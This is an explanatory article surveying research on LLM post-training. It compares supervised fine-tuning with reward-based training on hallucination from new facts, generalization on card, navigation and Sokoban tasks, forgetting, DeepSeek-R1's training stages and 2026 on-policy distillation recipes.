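Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), using short factual questions and a base version of Google's PaLM 2. They asked the model each question with ten different sets of worked examples, sampled many answers, and labeled a fact "unknown" if none of the answers was right. They then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

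The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. As it learned them, it did worse on other questions, and a simple formula fitted the results well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

K and U are the known and unknown examples that the model has learned, each as a share of the whole training set. If half the examples are unknown, a model that has learned only the known half should score 40.6%. Learning the unknown half as well should lower the score to 36.4%, a loss of 4.2 points. The measured loss was also 4.2 points, from 43.0% at the best stopping point to 38.8% after 50 epochs. Scores also fell on kinds of question that were not in the training data.

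Stopping training early avoided most of the harm, as did removing the unknown examples. The researchers also tried replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". The model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Its accuracy on the questions it answered no longer fell with longer training. But it answered only about 36% of all the questions correctly, down from 43%, so it had also declined some it could have answered.

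The study covers one model and short answers, and the lower accuracy could partly come from forgetting rather than guessing. Later work supports the guessing explanation. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites research showing that a fine-tuned model responds to unfamiliar questions the way its training examples responded to unknown ones. Other researchers found that newly learned answers become more probable even in irrelevant contexts. According to Gekhman and colleagues, Meta took such findings into account for Llama 3 by keeping its instruction data consistent with what the model had learned in pretraining.

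Training on rewards can discourage guessing, but only if a wrong answer scores lower than "I don't know". If a correct answer scores 1 point and anything else scores 0, a guess with a 10% chance of being right averages 0.1 points, while "I don't know" scores 0. If a wrong answer instead loses a point, guessing scores better on average only when the model is right more than half the time. Because the model is scored on its own attempts, it can learn to answer the questions it knows and decline the rest, without anyone having to sort them first.

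### Memorizing and generalizing

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, a widely cited comparison, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) concluded that imitation generalizes poorly. They trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on two tasks, each with a text version and an image version. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards into an equation that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a street-navigation task, the model trained with compass directions and had to use "left" and "right" in the test. The prompt always stated the current rules.

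Both methods started from the same lightly fine-tuned model and used the same amount of computation. The table shows the percentage of games solved and the percentage of correct moves in navigation, both under the new rules.

| Task | Starting model | More SFT | Training on rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Card game, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
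| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

More supervised training made the model worse on every test, while training on rewards made it better. But the gains in the card game were small, and the reward-trained models still failed most games. Without any supervised fine-tuning first, every attempt to train the model on the card game with rewards failed, because its rambling outputs contained no answer to score. Reward training also could not restore the performance of a model that had trained on demonstrations for too long.

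*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* traces the failure to the unchanging instructions in the training data. Its most telling experiment used Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle. The prompt gave new names for the four moves, but the program accepted only the old ones. A Qwen2.5 model trained on plain answers succeeded 93% of the time, so it had ignored the instruction and used the names from training. When the program required the new names, the same model scored zero.

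Varying the names during training fixed this, and adding written-out reasoning helped with harder puzzles. These are success rates for the same base model:

| Training | Original puzzle | Renamed moves (three versions) | Larger grid, two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answers | 98% | 0% | 19% |
| Plain answers, varied prompts | 91% | 84–92% | 9% |
| Written reasoning | 100% | 22–80% | 28% |
| Written reasoning, varied prompts | 100% | 97–100% | 40% |
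| Brief SFT, then rewards | 90% | 55–76% | 10% |

This shows that supervised fine-tuning does not have to lead to memorization, but it is weaker evidence that imitation can work without rewards. The written reasoning came from a Qwen3 model that the researchers had first trained on rewards for the same task, and they kept only its correct solutions. Their reward-trained Llama model was also a weak baseline, since it solved only 43% of the original puzzles.

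In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) suggest that the difference in generalization comes from the amount of data. They trained Qwen models on math and tested them on twelve other reasoning tasks. Training Qwen2.5-7B on rewards raised its average score on these tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. Supervised fine-tuning on one correct solution per problem did less well, but the reward-trained model had learned from eight attempts at each problem.

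Supervised fine-tuning on about 39,000 correct demonstrations, matching the number of correct attempts in training on rewards, performed almost as well as training on rewards. Adding about 98,000 wrong attempts, so that the total number of attempts also matched, made the two perform equally well. The wrong attempts may have helped because many of their steps were sound. Larger datasets also included more of the rare ways of solving a problem, and the fine-tuned models used these methods on the other tasks.

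The source of the demonstrations also mattered. In the best large dataset, 90% of the solutions came from the reward-trained version of the same model and 10% from the stronger Qwen3-14B. The model trained on this dataset generalized better than the reward-trained model. As in the Sokoban experiment, the best demonstrations came largely from training on rewards.

Some of the gap in these tests may also come from the format of the answers. After training on one solution per problem from Qwen3-14B, the model scored 1.1 on MMLU-Pro, down from 9.2. Most questions in that exam have ten options, so random guesses would score around 10. A score near zero probably means the grading program could not find an answer in the required format.

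### Which method forgets more

Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on math, chemistry questions and tool use, using both supervised fine-tuning and training on rewards, with dozens of settings for each. When the two methods reached the same score on the new task, supervised fine-tuning had usually lowered the model's scores on older abilities by much more.

The best predictor of forgetting was how far the model's responses on the new task had moved from the original model's, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. This explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition network, whichever method the researchers used, and 71% in the language models.

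Training on rewards tends to keep the divergence small because it can only reinforce responses that the model already writes. Demonstrations can come from anywhere. The researchers checked this explanation in two ways:

- In the image network, they worked out which correct labels were closest to the original model's predictions. Supervised training on those labels caused less forgetting than training on rewards.
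- They fine-tuned a model on the outputs of a reward-trained one. It matched the reward-trained model's balance between learning and forgetting.

A version of reward training that reinforced correct attempts and ignored wrong ones caused about as little forgetting as GRPO, so penalties for wrong answers were not the reason for the difference.

Other research examines which tokens cause forgetting. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that ordinary demonstrations contain many tokens that contradict the model's confident predictions, while the model's own outputs rarely do. Leaving these tokens out of the loss nearly eliminated forgetting on the paper's benchmarks. The contradiction can be about style rather than facts. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) found in its experiments that fitting a teacher's style was enough to cause errors on tasks the model had mastered, even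 though the teacher was always correct.

Estimates of how much models forget during supervised fine-tuning vary widely. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports an average loss of 33.2 points on general abilities. But Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, found that much of the forgetting came from the training settings. In one tool-use experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model, a lower learning rate and smaller batches reduced the new task's score by about 1 point but preserved more than 9 points on older abilities. Developers who choose settings only by the new task's score would miss this tradeoff.

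Joshi and colleagues mainly compared supervised fine-tuning with self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own outputs, guided by a copy of itself that has seen the demonstration. When settings were chosen for both learning and retention, the two methods performed about equally on chemistry and tool use. On bar exam questions, self-distillation produced a larger gain (26.7 points against 23.3) and a smaller loss of earlier abilities (5.4 against 9.9). In a separate test against GRPO, which trains on rewards, models given well-tuned supervised fine-tuning learned as much as those trained with GRPO and forgot almost nothing.

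This does not fully settle the disagreement, since Shenfeld and colleagues had also tried many settings. Training on the model's own outputs seems to make forgetting easier to avoid, but careful supervised fine-tuning can often avoid it too. Training on rewards can also cause forgetting. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) shows models losing the ability to solve some of the problems they were training on. InstructGPT's reward stage lowered scores on reading tests and French-to-English translation, and OpenAI reduced these drops by mixing in pretraining text.

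### DeepSeek-R1 as evidence for both

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with rewards instead of demonstrations, starting from its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and using math, code and similar problems. A correct solution earned 1 and anything else earned 0, according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes a further reward for following the required layout.

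R1-Zero scored 77.9% on a math benchmark, and the full R1, which also learned from demonstrations, scored 79.8%, according to Nature Asia. Demonstrations therefore added little to accuracy on that test. They were more useful for making the model pleasant to use, because R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes four stages for the full model:

1. Supervised fine-tuning on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning.
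2. Training on rewards for reasoning and for keeping to one language.
3. More supervised fine-tuning, on the model's own best solutions together with other material such as writing tasks. The survey puts this set at about 800,000 examples.
4. A final round of rewards, which also covered helpfulness and harmlessness.

Chu and colleagues' Llama model could not learn from rewards without demonstrations, and they attribute the difference to the base models. A model has to succeed sometimes before rewards can reinforce anything. If it solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, the chance of any success in a group of eight attempts is less than 1%.

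For the same reason, smaller models can gain more from R1's demonstrations than from their own training on rewards. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) notes that relatively small models can reason better after imitating a stronger model than after reinforcement learning. The Qwen model fine-tuned on R1's data and the OpenThoughts models both improved greatly at competition math from demonstrations alone. But the small models were copying skills that R1 had learned partly from rewards.

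### How recipes in 2026 divide the work

The leading open recipes of 2026, which merge specialist models through on-policy distillation, use both methods. As Lambert describes them, every specialist starts from the same supervised fine-tuned model, then trains on demonstrations from its own domain and finally on rewards. The loss for the merging stage is:

L(θ) = E[ Σₜ KL(π_T(· | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ‖ π_θ(· | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)) ], where the student π_θ writes y

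Here π_T is the teacher. The method takes something from each of the other two:

| Method | Who writes the response | What the model learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | A person or teacher model | The demonstrated token at every position |
| Training on rewards | The model itself | Usually one score for the whole response |
| On-policy distillation | The model itself | A teacher's probabilities at every position |

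The student still needs a capable teacher, which is why the specialists train on rewards first.

Training the specialists can be slow. Lambert reproduces figures from Microsoft AI for a million attempts made during one day of training. The median attempt took 2 minutes for instruction-following and 93 minutes for software engineering, where the model took 249 turns. At that pace, a model that almost never succeeded would waste most of the computation, so it makes sense to start with demonstrations even when most of the later training will use rewards.
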